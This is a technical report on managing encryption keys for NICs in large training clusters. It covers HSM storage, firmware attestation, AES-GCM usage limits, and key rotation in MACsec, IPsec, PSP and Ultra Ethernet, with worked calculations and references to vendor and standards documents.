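Google keeps its root key for stored data in ordinary memory on isolated machines and uses secure hardware only for the backup. This allows very fast recovery but relies on Google's control over those machines. HSMs are a better choice for an operator with one cluster and a small security team, with at least two in separate buildings, on the same independent management network as the authentication servers.

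Google keeps the wrapping keys for stored data recoverable indefinitely, because losing one would mean losing customers' files. Operators should not apply this policy to traffic keys. A lost traffic key can be replaced through a new handshake or delivery, so a backup would give a thief another place to find the key without a comparable benefit.

### Generating keys in the NIC or delivering them

A key that never leaves the chip where it was created is the easiest to protect. AWS encrypts the local drives in its servers with such keys. According to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*, a hardware module generates the drive keys, is the only place they exist, and destroys them when the customer's virtual machine stops. Customers cannot supply their own keys.

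A traffic key cannot stay in one chip, because at least two devices use it. The NIC can still generate the secrets used to establish it, such as the private key for its certificate or a PSP device key.

| | Secret generated in the NIC | Key delivered to the NIC |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Identity private key, PSP device key | Pre-shared CAK, Ultra Ethernet SDK |
| Copies elsewhere | None | Key manager, and sometimes the host |
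| Main dependence | The NIC's random number generator | The key manager and the delivery path |
| Use by a group | Impossible without exporting it | Straightforward |
| When the NIC fails | The secret is lost, and a new NIC creates another | The key manager can send the same key to a new NIC |

An operator can hardly check the random numbers a NIC generates on-chip, so a faulty design could give thousands of NICs predictable keys while they all appeared to work. Google's servers reduce this risk by mixing random data from the processor with unpredictable events such as the timing of disk seeks and network packets. A key manager could similarly send each NIC a random value to mix with its own before the NIC generates a key. The result would be unpredictable as long as at least one source was sound and the attacker had not seen that source's value.

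Generating identity keys in the NIC is the better choice, since nothing outside the NIC ever needs a copy. Group keys have to come from outside, so the checks before delivery matter more.

### Releasing keys only to approved firmware

A certificate proves that a NIC belongs to the cluster, but the NIC may have received faulty or malicious firmware since the certificate was issued. With attested release, the key manager requests fresh firmware measurements each time a NIC starts, and sends keys only if the measurements match an approved version.

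A device can also apply a similar check to itself. AWS servers have add-in boards called Nitro Cards, which handle networking and storage separately from the main processors. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how the main card starts. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and measurements, locks a set of decryption keys to the expected firmware. If the measurements match, the card can decrypt the data it needs to continue starting. If they don't, the data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.

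The local check works without a network connection, but changing the approved version means updating every device. With remote checking, the operator can reject a vulnerable firmware version everywhere by editing one list. The two work well together because a NIC that has passed its local check can start far enough to answer the key manager.

Attestation complicates firmware updates. If an operator installs new firmware on 65,536 NICs before adding its hash to the approved list, each NIC will lose access to its keys at its next check. The operator should approve the new version before installing it and keep the old version on the list until the update is complete. AWS can update Nitro Card firmware while customers' machines keep running, so a measurement from the last restart may no longer match the code in use.

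Ordinary servers can check the signatures quickly after a full restart, and they don't need an HSM because verification uses only public keys. In Microsoft's measurements, one partition of an Azure Managed HSM verified 130 elliptic-curve signatures a second, so 65,536 checks would take it over eight minutes.

Measurements show which firmware a NIC loaded, but not whether that firmware has bugs or whether an attacker has exploited one since. To reduce that risk, AWS has used formal methods (mathematical checks of a program's behaviour) to prove that the code reading control messages on the main Nitro Card has no memory-safety errors for any network input. Most NIC buyers cannot get such a proof, so they need to be able to update firmware quickly and refuse keys to NICs running versions with known bugs.

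### Confidential virtual machines and PCIe links

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it, which also prevents the NIC from reading it. To send data, the virtual machine has to encrypt it in software and then copy it into memory that the hypervisor can see. A hypervisor could also imitate a NIC and collect any traffic keys that the virtual machine tried to install.

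The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), from the group that maintains the PCIe standard for connecting devices to processors, lets the virtual machine admit a real NIC. A security manager, which is trusted firmware outside the hypervisor's control, carries out most of the work:

1. The security manager opens an SPDM session with the NIC and sets up encryption on the PCIe connection.
2. It locks the settings of the virtual function that the virtual machine will use.
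3. The virtual machine checks the NIC's certificate, its measurements and a report of the locked settings.
4. If the virtual machine accepts them, the security manager activates the virtual function, and the NIC can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.
5. If anyone changes a locked setting later, the NIC puts the virtual function into an error state and stops the transfers.

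The virtual machine can now give the NIC a traffic key that the hypervisor cannot read, but it still has to trust the NIC's firmware. On a DPU that runs the cloud operator's software, TDISP protects the tenant from the operator only if that software cannot read the traffic keys or the decrypted data.

PCIe encryption, called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), needs its own AES-GCM keys. IDE divides traffic into three classes, roughly writes, requests and replies, and uses a separate key for each class in each direction. The security manager generates these six keys, sends them to the NIC in the SPDM session, and writes them into the processor's PCIe port. With one encrypted connection per NIC, the example cluster would have 393,216 IDE keys. These keys put no load on the key manager because each server generates its own.

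SPDM can set keys on scale-up links in the same way. In a rack of 72 accelerators with a separate key for each direction between every pair, a trusted manager would open 72 SPDM sessions and send 142 keys in each. Each key goes to two accelerators, so there would be 5,112 different keys, which is a small task for one rack. It is harder for a buyer to determine whether the switches between the accelerators also need the keys, because that depends on the vendor's design.

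### What cloud operators disclose

Google describes its network encryption in the most detail. According to Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* (2025), when two hosts communicate, they agree on a session key over a channel protected by ALTS and use it for traffic between their virtual machines. ALTS combines elliptic-curve key exchange with ML-KEM, and it encrypts with PSP where a suitable NIC is available. Google also attaches a security token to each flow, and the receiving host checks the token so that a compromised host cannot send packets that appear to come from another host.

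Google states that it rotates session keys "periodically", without giving an interval. Its internal CA stores the root signing keys for ALTS, but the paper does not state whether an HSM protects them. The paper also excludes NVLink, which connects GPUs, and ICI, which connects Google's TPU accelerators. These links carry much of the traffic in training, and customers cannot tell from the paper whether Google encrypts them.

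AWS says its keys for network traffic exist unencrypted only in the protected memory of the Nitro Cards, where neither AWS staff nor software on the server's main processors can access them. The cards use 256-bit keys to encrypt traffic between many types of virtual machine, including ones with NVIDIA GPUs and AWS's Trainium accelerators. They do so only when both machines are in the same region and in the same or directly connected private networks, and the traffic does not pass through a device such as a load balancer.

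It is less clear how two Nitro Cards come to share a key. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro components never start outbound communication in normal operation and only answer commands. A card presumably cannot request a key from a KMS, so some other service must deliver keys or start the exchange. AWS does not describe that service or give a rotation interval. For traffic between regions, AWS's *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls* states only that AWS handles key agreement and management.

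That article describes how customers can check that their traffic is encrypted. In monitor mode, their network logs record whether Nitro hardware, the application, or both encrypted each flow. In enforce mode, AWS blocks resources that could send unencrypted traffic. Customers still have to trust AWS about how it manages the keys. For customers who want to manage keys for their own software, AWS lists NitroTPM and Nitro Enclaves, which can prove the state of a customer's system and generate keys in it.

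Microsoft's *Azure Integrated Hardware Security Module overview* describes an HSM attached to each supported server at no extra charge. The HSM can encrypt with 256-bit AES-GCM and sign with RSA or elliptic-curve keys. It avoids network calls to a shared service and would suit the private key that a node agent uses to authenticate. But it is a separate device from the NIC, so a traffic key would still have to travel between them.

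Microsoft's staff must be able to repair hardware and update firmware for its shared HSM service without getting access to customers' keys. *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* explains that Microsoft does this by combining HSMs with confidential computing. An operator that runs its own key manager has the same problem and could solve it the same way, by running the key manager in a confidential virtual machine and having the KMS release the database key only after attestation. The server's administrators could then restart or move the key manager but not read its memory.

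Meta's fbthrift library delivers PSP keys over TLS, so a cluster operator who adopts it still has to decide where to keep the private keys for the TLS certificates and who may issue those certificates.

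## How long a key may be used: packet counters and cipher limits

However carefully an operator stores and delivers a key, NICs can use it only for so long. Four limits apply, and they are easy to confuse:

- The packet counter runs out. The next packet would repeat a nonce, so the NIC must stop sending under that key.
- The key has encrypted so much data that AES-GCM no longer offers the safety margin the operator wants. Nothing breaks at that moment, but an attacker's chances keep growing.
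- The supply of SPIs runs out. This limits how many keys a PSP NIC can issue, however few packets each key encrypts.
- A date set by policy arrives. Operators choose it mainly to limit how much traffic one stolen key exposes.

### From packet counts to time

The time a key lasts is a simple division:

time = packets allowed / packets per second

An 800 Gb/s NIC sends about 24.4 million 4,096-byte packets per second (800 × 10⁹ / (4,096 × 8)). Shorter packets use up the packet counter faster. The smallest encrypted packet takes up roughly 128 bytes on the link, and at that size the NIC sends 781 million per second.

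| Packets | Where the number comes from | 4,096-byte packets | 128-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁷ | Lower cipher limit for Ultra Ethernet | 5.5 s | 0.17 s |
| 2 billion | Longest encrypted Ultra Ethernet connection | 82 s | 2.6 s |
| 2³² | MACsec's original packet number | 2.9 min | 5.5 s |
| 2³⁴ | Upper cipher limit, rounded down | 11.7 min | 22 s |
| 2³⁴·⁵ | Upper cipher limit for Ultra Ethernet | 16.6 min | 31 s |
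| 2⁴⁸ | Ultra Ethernet's packet counter | 133 days | 4.2 days |
| 2⁶⁴ | MACsec's extended packet number | 24,000 years | 750 years |

These times assume that one NIC sends all its traffic under one key. If it splits that traffic equally among 31 peers, with a separate key for each, each key lasts 31 times as long, so 2²⁷ packets take 2.8 minutes and 2³⁴·⁵ take 8.6 hours.

### MACsec's 32-bit and 64-bit packet numbers

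MACsec originally had only 32-bit packet numbers, and MKA replaces the SAK before they run out. IEEE 802.1X sets the threshold at 75% of 2³², or 3,221,225,472 (0xC0000000). Some vendor documents give the same figure, but others give 75% of 2³¹ − 1. A device that used the lower figure would be safe but would change keys twice as often as necessary.

With 4,096-byte packets, an 800 Gb/s link reaches the threshold after 132 seconds and then has 44 seconds to change keys. With 128-byte packets, it has only 1.4 seconds to change keys, less than the two seconds between routine MKA messages. A 40 Gb/s link takes nearly two minutes to use up its 32-bit packet numbers even with 128-byte packets, much longer than the few seconds vendors sometimes suggest.

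Extended packet numbering (XPN) lengthens the packet number to 64 bits, but each packet still carries only the lower 32, so its size doesn't change. Both ends keep track of the upper 32 bits, and the receiver adds one to them when the lower bits start again from zero. The receiver would get the upper bits wrong only if it missed about two billion packets in a row.

The longer packet number leaves less room in the 96-bit nonce for the sender's identity. The original nonce joins a 64-bit sender identifier, based on the port's hardware address, to the 32-bit packet number. *SSCI assignment for MACsec XPN Cipher Suites* (Seaman, 2016) describes how XPN replaces that identifier with a 32-bit one. Devices work out the short identifiers by sorting the long ones from highest to lowest and numbering them from 1.

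On a link between two devices, each device always knows both identifiers. In a larger group, a member that has not yet heard from everyone might choose the wrong short identifier and repeat another member's nonces, so it has to wait until it has heard from them all. Seaman proposed that the key server send a sorted list of the members, along with its own short identifier. For example, if the key server's short identifier is 2, three other members can work out that theirs are 1, 3 and 4, even if they have not heard from one another.

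XPN removes the packet counter as a practical limit but does not change the cipher limit. With XPN, a link configured to change its SAK only when packet numbers run out will in practice never change it, so the link also needs a limit on time or data.

### What the AES-GCM limit measures

Under one key, AES always turns different inputs into different outputs. AES-GCM's keystream therefore never contains the same 128-bit block twice, whereas truly random blocks would eventually repeat. An attacker who knows a lot of the plaintext can compute the keystream and notice the missing repetitions. Cryptographers call the attacker's edge over blind guessing the advantage. RFC 9001, the standard for encrypting the QUIC transport protocol, uses this bound for a single key:

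advantage ≤ 2 × (q × L)² / 2¹²⁸

Here q is the number of packets and L is their length in 16-byte blocks. RFC 9001 sets a target advantage of at most 2⁻⁵⁷, which allows 2³⁵ blocks, or 550 gigabytes. A 4,096-byte packet contains 2⁸ blocks, so the limit is 2²⁷ packets. An 800 Gb/s link carries 550 gigabytes in 5.5 seconds regardless of packet size, but a NIC that counts only packets must be set to count each one as maximum length.

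Hoefler and colleagues put the limit for Ultra Ethernet between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on whether the security model considers one user or many. The lower figure matches the calculation above, but they do not show how they derived the upper one. By the same formula, 2³⁴·⁵ packets of 4,096 bytes give an advantage of 2⁻⁴², or about one in 4.4 trillion.

The upper figure may also count blocks rather than packets. TLS 1.3 allows 2²⁴·⁵ records of up to 2¹⁰ blocks each under one key, or 2³⁴·⁵ blocks. If the Ultra Ethernet figure comes from this calculation, it corresponds to only 2²⁶·⁵ packets, or 3.9 seconds at full speed. Planning for 2²⁷ packets per key is safer wherever the NIC can change keys by itself.

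Exceeding the limit is much less serious than repeating a nonce, because noticing a pattern in the keystream reveals very little about the plaintext. Suppose an attacker knows 2⁴²·⁵ blocks of keystream and wants to decrypt one more block. They can rule out those 2⁴²·⁵ values for its keystream, but almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possibilities remain. In the discussion that *Planned revision of NIST SP 800-38D* (Dworkin, 2025) opened, the cryptographer John Preuß Mattsson wrote that he could find no published result for the small fraction of a bit such an attacker recovers, so he calculated it.

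However, the attacker's advantage grows with the square of the data. On a MACsec link running at 800 Gb/s for a year under one SAK, it would reach about one in 4,400. This is not urgent, but there is no reason to accept it when MKA can replace the SAK in seconds.

Forgery attempts set a separate limit on how long a key may be used. With a 16-byte tag and 4,096-byte packets, each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁰. An attacker who sent forgeries at full speed for a year would have less than one chance in 10²¹ of succeeding. Campagna (2026), in *GCM-SST*, argues that GCM's rules on the number and length of messages are still too loose, and that its authentication weaknesses do the most damage with short tags. A cluster should therefore keep the full 16-byte tag.

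### One key or many, and the dispute over PSP

An attacker who taps many cables collects traffic encrypted under many keys and may need to break only one of them. Multi-user bounds account for this in two ways.

An attacker's small advantages against separate keys add up, and the sparse job with 31 peers per NIC has about two million traffic keys. Keeping the combined advantage below 2⁻⁵⁷ would limit each key to about 94,000 packets, which a NIC sending at full speed to 31 peers would use up in 0.12 seconds. An operator who wants a cluster-wide guarantee will realistically have to accept a larger advantage.

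Using many keys also makes it easier to guess one of them. Suppose many senders encrypt the same known text with the same nonce, each under its own key. An attacker can encrypt that text once under a trial key and compare the result with every recorded packet, which tests one guess against all the keys. With two million keys, the expected work to find one falls from about 2²⁵⁶ guesses to 2²³⁵ for 256-bit keys, and from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹⁰⁷ for 128-bit keys.

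A nonce mask like the one in TSS makes this attack harder because the attacker no longer knows which nonce went into AES. Hoefler and colleagues give this as the reason for the mask. Both ends must apply exactly the same mask, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) clarify which 96 bits of the key derivation's output to use.

PSP has no mask, and in July 2026 a dispute arose over whether to add one and whether the multi-user bound applies to PSP. PSP can have millions of keys in use at once, and anyone on the path can read its nonce, which consists of the SPI and the IV. NICs also tend to number their SPIs from the same starting point, so the same SPI occurs on many NICs. But if the IV comes from a clock with nanosecond ticks, two NICs produce the same nonce only when they use the same SPI in the same nanosecond, so a guess tests very few keys at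 once.

The mask would not change how an attacker's advantage adds up across keys, so it cannot extend the life of a PSP key. Guessing a 256-bit key is already infeasible, so masking is more useful for 128-bit keys or for NICs that fill the IV from a counter starting at zero. It would add one AES operation per key derivation and 12 bytes per stored transmit key. It would also require a new protocol version, because a NIC without the mask could not decrypt the packets. An operator can get more protection today by choosing 256-bit keys.

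### NIST's revision of GCM

NIST's limit of 2³² packets per key for GCM applies only to nonces chosen at random. Among 2³² random 96-bit nonces, the chance of a repetition is about 2⁻³³. Protocols that derive nonces from a packet counter never repeat one by chance, so the limit does not apply to them. MACsec's original packet number also has a range of 2³², but this is a coincidence.

NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops considered the frequent rekeying this limit causes a significant problem. The call offers two remedies. One derives a fresh key and nonce from a longer random value, which is probably quicker to approve and deploy. The other uses a cipher with 256-bit blocks.

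By June 2026, NIST was preparing parameters for the second option, called wGCM. NIST proposed 192-bit nonces and asked whether 2⁶⁴ packets per key would be enough. It also suggested splitting a counter-based nonce into 96 bits for the sender and 96 for the count, which would be ample for a cluster. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. wGCM does not help NICs already in use, because their circuits encrypt 128-bit blocks.

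NIST (2024) plans smaller changes to ordinary GCM. It intends to remove tags shorter than 96 bits and to clarify that it approves TLS 1.3's nonce construction. Like TSS, TLS 1.3 XORs a counter with a secret value, so the clarification should make it easier to argue that masked nonces comply. NIST has not proposed a new packet limit for counter-based nonces, so operators still have to choose their own.

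### One group key at full speed

Suppose that all 65,536 NICs in the example cluster use TSS in direct mode, with one undivided group key, and send at full speed. Together they send 1.6 trillion packets a second:

2³⁴·⁵ / (1.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 15 milliseconds

Together, the NICs would reach the lower limit of 2²⁷ packets in 84 microseconds. Delivering a new key to every NIC takes 6.6 seconds at the rate assumed earlier, so the key manager could not keep up. Each NIC has its own packet counter and would take 133 days to use it up, so the counters don't require such frequent key changes.

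Even a smaller group, the 1,024 NICs of a single job, would reach 2³⁴·⁵ packets in just under a second. If they kept the same key for a day, the attacker's advantage could rise to about one in 550.

Cluster mode solves this problem because each key encrypts only one NIC's packets and the Rekey field changes that key automatically. If Rekey is the top 16 bits of the 48-bit counter, as in the specification's test example, the key changes every 2³² packets, or 2.9 minutes. If it is the top 21 bits, the key changes every 2²⁷ packets, or 5.5 seconds, which meets the stricter limit without any work by the key manager. Large domains with heavy traffic should therefore use cluster mode with Rekey turned on, and only small or lightly used domains should use direct mode.

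### 100,000 new PSP connections a second

The Netdev slides on PSP set a goal of more than 100,000 new connections a second. A PSP NIC has 31 bits of SPI for each device key, so at that rate:

2³¹ / 100,000 ≈ 21,475 seconds, or about 6 hours

If the NIC issued the same SPI twice under one device key, it would derive the same traffic key both times. The earlier connection's sender could then decrypt the new connection's packets, and the two senders could use the same nonces with that key. IPsec does not have this problem because its SPI only points to a table entry, so the NIC can reuse the SPI with a new random key.

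PSP's specification requires the lower 31 bits of the SPI to be non-zero but does not state what to do when those values run out. Linux's simulated PSP device used to reuse old values, but Zahka's May 2026 patches made it refuse to issue more keys instead. The patches also restart the count after each change of device key, which is safe because the same SPI then leads to a different traffic key. The reviewer, Willem de Bruijn, agreed with both changes. A buyer should ask whether a physical NIC handles both cases the same way.

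Refusing new connections protects the old ones but causes an outage, so a busy host has to replace its device key before the SPIs run out. Replacing the key more often shortens the life of every connection, because the NIC keeps only two device keys. According to the Linux kernel documentation, applications should reconnect after one replacement and before the next. A connection can therefore last 24 to 48 hours if the key is replaced daily, but only 6 to 12 hours if it is replaced every six hours.

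Replacing the key daily is enough for up to about 24,800 new connections a second. A training job with 31 peers per NIC will stay far below that rate, even if it restarts every minute.

### Dates set by policy

Policy usually limits a key's lifetime to hours or days, which is long compared with the time a link at these speeds takes to reach a packet limit. In one hour, an 800 Gb/s link can carry 360 terabytes under one key. Seaman notes that in many networks, regular reauthentication produces a fresh CAK, and with it a fresh SAK, before packet numbers run out. Reauthentication is too infrequent for a busy 800 Gb/s link with 32-bit packet numbers, which needs a new SAK about every two minutes. An operator should set both an expiry date and a packet limit, and replace the key when it reaches either.

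### Restarts and clock changes

All these limits assume that the NIC never goes back to an earlier nonce. Each protocol prevents this differently:

| Protocol | Contents of the 96-bit nonce | What must happen if a sender loses its place |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec, 32-bit | 64-bit sender identifier, 32-bit packet number | MKA issues a fresh SAK |
| MACsec, XPN | 32-bit short identifier, 64-bit packet number, combined with a salt | MKA issues a fresh SAK |
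| IPsec | 32-bit fixed part, 64-bit IV | The endpoints or controller install new keys |
| PSP | 32-bit SPI, 64-bit IV | The sender gets new keys from its peers |
| TSS with a 32-bit source | 32-bit source, 16-bit epoch, 48-bit counter, combined with a mask | The SDME raises the epoch or replaces the SDK |

MKA handles restarts most thoroughly. A restarted device has a new random identifier, which forces the key server to issue a fresh SAK. Seaman also proposed that a device start over whenever its sender identifier changes, because that identifier is part of the nonce.

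PSP is easier to get wrong. When a NIC restarts, it can generate a new device key, but that protects only the traffic it receives. Its transmit keys came from its peers and may still be in the host's memory. If the host reloads those keys after the NIC's clock has reset to zero, the NIC could repeat nonces. The host must therefore discard its transmit keys after a NIC restart and request new ones.

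Setting the clock back has the same effect, even without a restart. Suppose a NIC uses one busy connection and fills the IV from a nanosecond clock, and software sets that clock back by one millisecond. The NIC sends about 24,400 packets in the repeated millisecond. It has already used 2.4% of that millisecond's clock values as IVs, so if the timing is random, about 600 packets repeat a nonce. A single repetition is enough to endanger authentication. The NIC should take its IVs from a clock that software cannot set, or store the last IV and use only higher ones.

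In TSS, the epoch and packet counter together form a 64-bit value that Hoefler and colleagues call the time stamp counter. A NIC that returns without its counter needs a higher epoch, and there are 65,536 epochs. If a large domain needed a new epoch every ten minutes, it would run out after 455 days, and the SDME would then have to replace the SDK.

A NIC can be made safe against power loss in two simple ways. It can keep its keys only in volatile memory, so that they are lost along with the counter, or it can save a counter value well ahead of the one in use and continue from that value after a restart. With a margin of 2³⁰ packets, it would have to save a new value at least every 44 seconds. Each restart would skip at most about a billion numbers, and a 48-bit counter has room for 262,144 such jumps.

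### Replay limits

A receiver that tracks packet numbers can reject replays only while each number identifies a single packet. Ultra Ethernet's delivery layer has its own 32-bit packet sequence number (PSN), separate from the TSS counter. When the PSN restarts from zero, a receiver could accept an old packet as new. Hoefler and colleagues therefore require the NIC to close and reopen each encrypted packet delivery context (Ultra Ethernet's short-lived connection) after two billion packets, though the key stays the same. A connection reaches that limit in 82 seconds if it uses the whole link, or in 42 minutes if the NIC divides its traffic among 31 peers.

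Each reopening gives an attacker another chance to replay a recorded opening packet. Ultra Ethernet has two ways to prevent such replays. In one, the sender first sends an empty packet to request a starting PSN, and the receiver replies with a random one. This exchange adds a round trip.

The other method usually avoids the delay. For the secure domain, each NIC stores the PSN at which it starts new connections and the lowest PSN it accepts for incoming ones. Both are initially zero. When a connection closes, the receiver raises its minimum to one more than the last PSN and sends the new minimum to the sender, which starts its next connection there. A replayed opening packet has a PSN below the minimum, so the receiver rejects it. If a genuine sender starts too low, the receiver replies with the PSN to use, and that connection takes one extra round trip.

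## Replacing keys while traffic flows

A job that runs for weeks has to change keys without stopping. To avoid losing packets, every receiver must install the new key before any sender uses it, and must keep the old key until the last packets encrypted under it have arrived. Receivers hold both keys during the change and use a label in each packet to choose the right one.

Suppose that NIC A switches to a new key two seconds before NIC B receives it. Both have 800 Gb/s links, and a round trip takes 10 microseconds, the target that Hoefler and colleagues mention for fast networks. If A's retransmission timer is set to 1 millisecond, the failure develops like this:

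| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A sends its first packet under the new key |
| 5 µs | The packet reaches B, which has no key for its label and drops it |
| 10 µs | A has sent about 244 packets without an acknowledgement. It has reached its limit on unacknowledged data and stops |
| 1 ms | A's timer expires. A resends the data under the new key, and B drops it again |
| A few ms | Other accelerators run out of work while they wait for B's part of the result, and the collective operation stalls |
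| 2 s | B installs the key, A's next attempt succeeds, and the collective resumes |
| Later, if B never gets the key | A gives up and closes the connection, which usually ends the job |

In a job with 1,024 accelerators, this two-second stall wastes about 34 accelerator-minutes. The same stall happens if B removes the old key while A is still sending under it. From A's side, both mistakes look like ordinary packet loss, so an operator has to check B's error counters to find the cause.

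### MKA: the latest key and the old key

MACsec packets have a two-bit association number (AN), which MKA advances with each new SAK. Every MKA message has one set of fields for the latest key and another for the old key, where a device reports whether it is receiving and sending under each. Seaman describes the exchange message by message. Between a switch and a NIC, it goes like this:

1. The switch, as key server, installs the new SAK for receiving and sends the NIC a wrapped copy. Both devices keep sending under the old SAK.
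2. The NIC installs the new SAK and reports that it can receive under it.
3. The switch starts sending under the new SAK and reports this.
4. The NIC starts sending under the new SAK too.
5. After a short delay, both devices delete the old SAK.

In a group, the key server can delay step 3 until every member has reported. It can issue another SAK without waiting for all of them, because otherwise one failed member could block every later change. Members that stay silent for six seconds drop out of the group anyway.

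The hardware may still interrupt traffic briefly. Intel's *MACsec Software Rekeying* gives an example sequence in which software loads the new key and packet number with transmission disabled and makes sure that no outgoing traffic is entering the hardware. Packets can wait in the host's memory during such a pause, so it delays traffic but need not cause packet loss.

#### A fault in detecting when packet numbers run out

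With 32-bit packet numbers, the key server has to notice when a SAK is nearly used up, which it does by reading the packet numbers that other devices report. *MKA pending PN exhaustion* (Seaman, 2017) describes an inconsistency in the standard that could make the key server fail to notice. Brian Weis first raised the problem.

One clause required the key server to monitor the packet number in the latest-key fields. But under another part of the standard, a device empties those fields soon after a key change is complete and moves the current SAK's details to the old-key fields, where they stay for most of the key's life. If a key server follows the first clause and its peer follows the second, the key server never detects that the packet number has reached the threshold and never issues a new SAK. On a fully loaded 800 Gb/s link, traffic then stops within three minutes.

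Seaman proposed that the key server look for the most recent SAK in either set of fields. This works with devices that follow either reading. It also avoids changing the part of the standard that controls when devices switch keys, where a mistake could cause new faults. The check is unnecessary with 64-bit packet numbers. To test a pair of devices that still use 32-bit numbers, an operator can send more than 3.2 billion packets, which takes just over two minutes at full speed, and check that a new SAK appears.

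### IKEv2: replacing a child SA

IPsec's old and new associations have different SPIs, so they can exist side by side. RFC 7296 lets either end start the replacement:

1. The initiator sends a CREATE_CHILD_SA request that identifies the old association.
2. The responder installs the new keys, replies, and keeps sending under the old association.
3. The initiator processes the reply, installs the new keys and starts sending under them.
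4. The responder switches when it receives a valid packet under the new association, or a request to delete the old one.
5. The initiator asks the responder to delete the old association.

The standard also allows the responder to switch as soon as it has replied. Its first packets may then arrive before the initiator has installed the new keys, so waiting is safer. Both ends should keep the old receive keys for a few seconds after step 5, because packets on different paths can arrive out of order.

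IKEv2 does not negotiate key lifetimes. Each end applies its own limit, and if the limits match, both may start a replacement at the same time. They then have two new pairs of associations as well as the old pair. Traffic continues, but each NIC temporarily stores six table entries for that peer instead of two.

If both ends of a link start replacing the same keys at once, RFC 7296 settles the collision by comparing the four random numbers from the two exchanges. The end that started the exchange containing the lowest number closes the new security associations it created. The other end then deletes the old associations. Adding a random offset to each key's lifetime makes collisions rarer and keeps thousands of node pairs that started together from all changing keys at the same time.

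### PSP: reconnect before the second rotation

A PSP receiver can derive a traffic key as soon as it has issued that key, and the sender cannot use the key before receiving it, so PSP always satisfies the first half of the rule. The remaining danger is removing the old key too early.

A NIC holds two device keys, and the top bit of the SPI (the phase bit) selects which one to use. Each rotation, usually daily, overwrites the older key, and any connection that still depends on that key fails.

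According to the Linux kernel documentation, a management program, not the application, normally triggers the rotation. Linux then notifies applications so that they can reconnect in time. An application that ignores the notification keeps working for up to a day and then loses its connections. The cause may be hard to trace by then, so the management program should check that no connection still uses the older device key before it rotates again.

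In the netdevconf slides, Intel's engineers asked for NICs to be able to start a rotation themselves when a time limit passes or the SPIs run out. That would keep a busy server from running out of SPIs if the management program failed, but two rotations close together could cut off connections that had no time to change keys.

Google changes the PSP keys on existing connections, according to Richardson (2024), a Google engineer, in the Linux mailing-list thread *psp: add documentation*. During the change, the receiver has to accept both the current and the previous SPI, and the sender has to keep its old key until every packet already queued under it has left. Richardson suggested waiting a minute or two. Kicinski, in the same thread, preferred to wait until each connection's send queue had been empty at least once, which adapts to slow connections but needs more bookkeeping. The sender doesn't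 need this wait if its NIC takes the key from each packet's descriptor.

A few packets can still be lost when an old device key is retired. In the thread *psp: track generations of device key*, de Bruijn (2025) described a case in which the NIC decrypts a packet and queues it for the host just before a rotation. The host then updates its list of valid keys and discards the packet, although it was genuine. TCP will resend the data, but only if the connection already has a newer key.

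### Ultra Ethernet: a new SDK or a new derived key

TSS has only two ANs, one for each stored SDK. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium specifies these steps for replacing an SDK:

1. The SDME tells every NIC in the domain to move to the other AN, and supplies the new SDK or instructions for deriving it.
2. Each NIC puts the SDK in the matching slot, accepts both ANs, and selects the new AN for sending.
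3. All NICs send under the new AN, with their packet counters restarted from zero.
4. After a transition period, which must be shorter than the key's lifetime, the NICs stop accepting the old AN.

Step 2 combines installing a key with selecting it for sending. In a large domain, a NIC that did both as soon as it received the key could send under it several seconds before other members had it. The SDME should instead command every NIC to install the SDK and accept both ANs, wait until all of them have acknowledged, and then command them to start sending under the new SDK.

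Separating these commands creates a risk because the epoch also returns to zero when the SDK changes. A NIC that reset its epoch on installing the new SDK, while still sending under the old one, could repeat nonces. It should reset the epoch and counter only when it sends its first packet under the new SDK. Version 1.0.1 of the specification also lists only one current epoch per domain in the NIC's table. If the operator has configured a NIC to drop packets from old epochs, and it is still at epoch 5, it may therefore reject epoch-0 packets from members that have already switched. NICs need a separate epoch for each SDK, or the operator has to turn that check off during the change.

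The nonce mask has a similar problem in direct mode, because the table has two SDKs but only one mask. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Release Notes* (2026) for version 1.0.3 list the key rotation section among those that now clarify how to create the mask. An operator with NICs from several vendors should test them while both keys are active.

The two-bit setting for accepted ANs is also worth testing. The value 01 accepts only AN 1, and 10 accepts only AN 0. A driver that numbered the bits in reverse would remove the new key and keep the old one.

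Cluster mode can change traffic keys without any of these steps, although the SDK stays the same. The receiver computes the key from the counter in each packet, so it can decrypt packets from before and after a change in whatever order they arrive. All members need the same Rekey settings, because a NIC that takes different bits from the counter derives the wrong key.

### Rotating one key on 65,536 NICs

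Suppose that the whole example cluster is one secure domain, and the key manager can deliver 10,000 keys a second. The response times here are assumptions, with 0.1% of NICs missing the first deadline:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The key manager starts delivering the new SDK. NICs install it and accept both keys, but keep sending under the old one |
| 6.6 s | The key manager has sent every NIC its copy |
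| 10 s | 65,470 NICs have acknowledged. The key manager sends the SDK again to the other 66 |
| 30 s | Two NICs still have not answered, because their nodes have crashed |
| 60 s | The scheduler has removed those nodes, and the key manager tells the rest to send under the new SDK |
| 70 s | Every NIC has switched |
| 130 s | The key manager starts telling NICs to remove the old SDK |

An acknowledgement should prove that the NIC has the right key. For example, the NIC could use the new SDK to compute a short authentication code over its identifier, and the key manager could check the code. Otherwise, a NIC that stored a damaged key would acknowledge it and fail only when traffic switched to that key.

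Retries deal with most late NICs. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the expected number of NICs without the key falls from 66 after one attempt to 0.07 after two. NICs that miss several attempts probably have a fault that more retries won't fix, such as a crashed node agent or a broken management link.

The length of the overlap depends mainly on how far apart in time the NICs switch. Packets spend microseconds to milliseconds in the network, but sending the switch command to every NIC takes 6.6 seconds, and longer if some miss it. TSS requires a new counter value for every packet sent, so a retransmission after the switch can use the new SDK and does not extend the overlap. Keeping the old SDK for a minute after the last acknowledgement leaves ample room for delays. After an eviction, the operator should cut this to a second or less.

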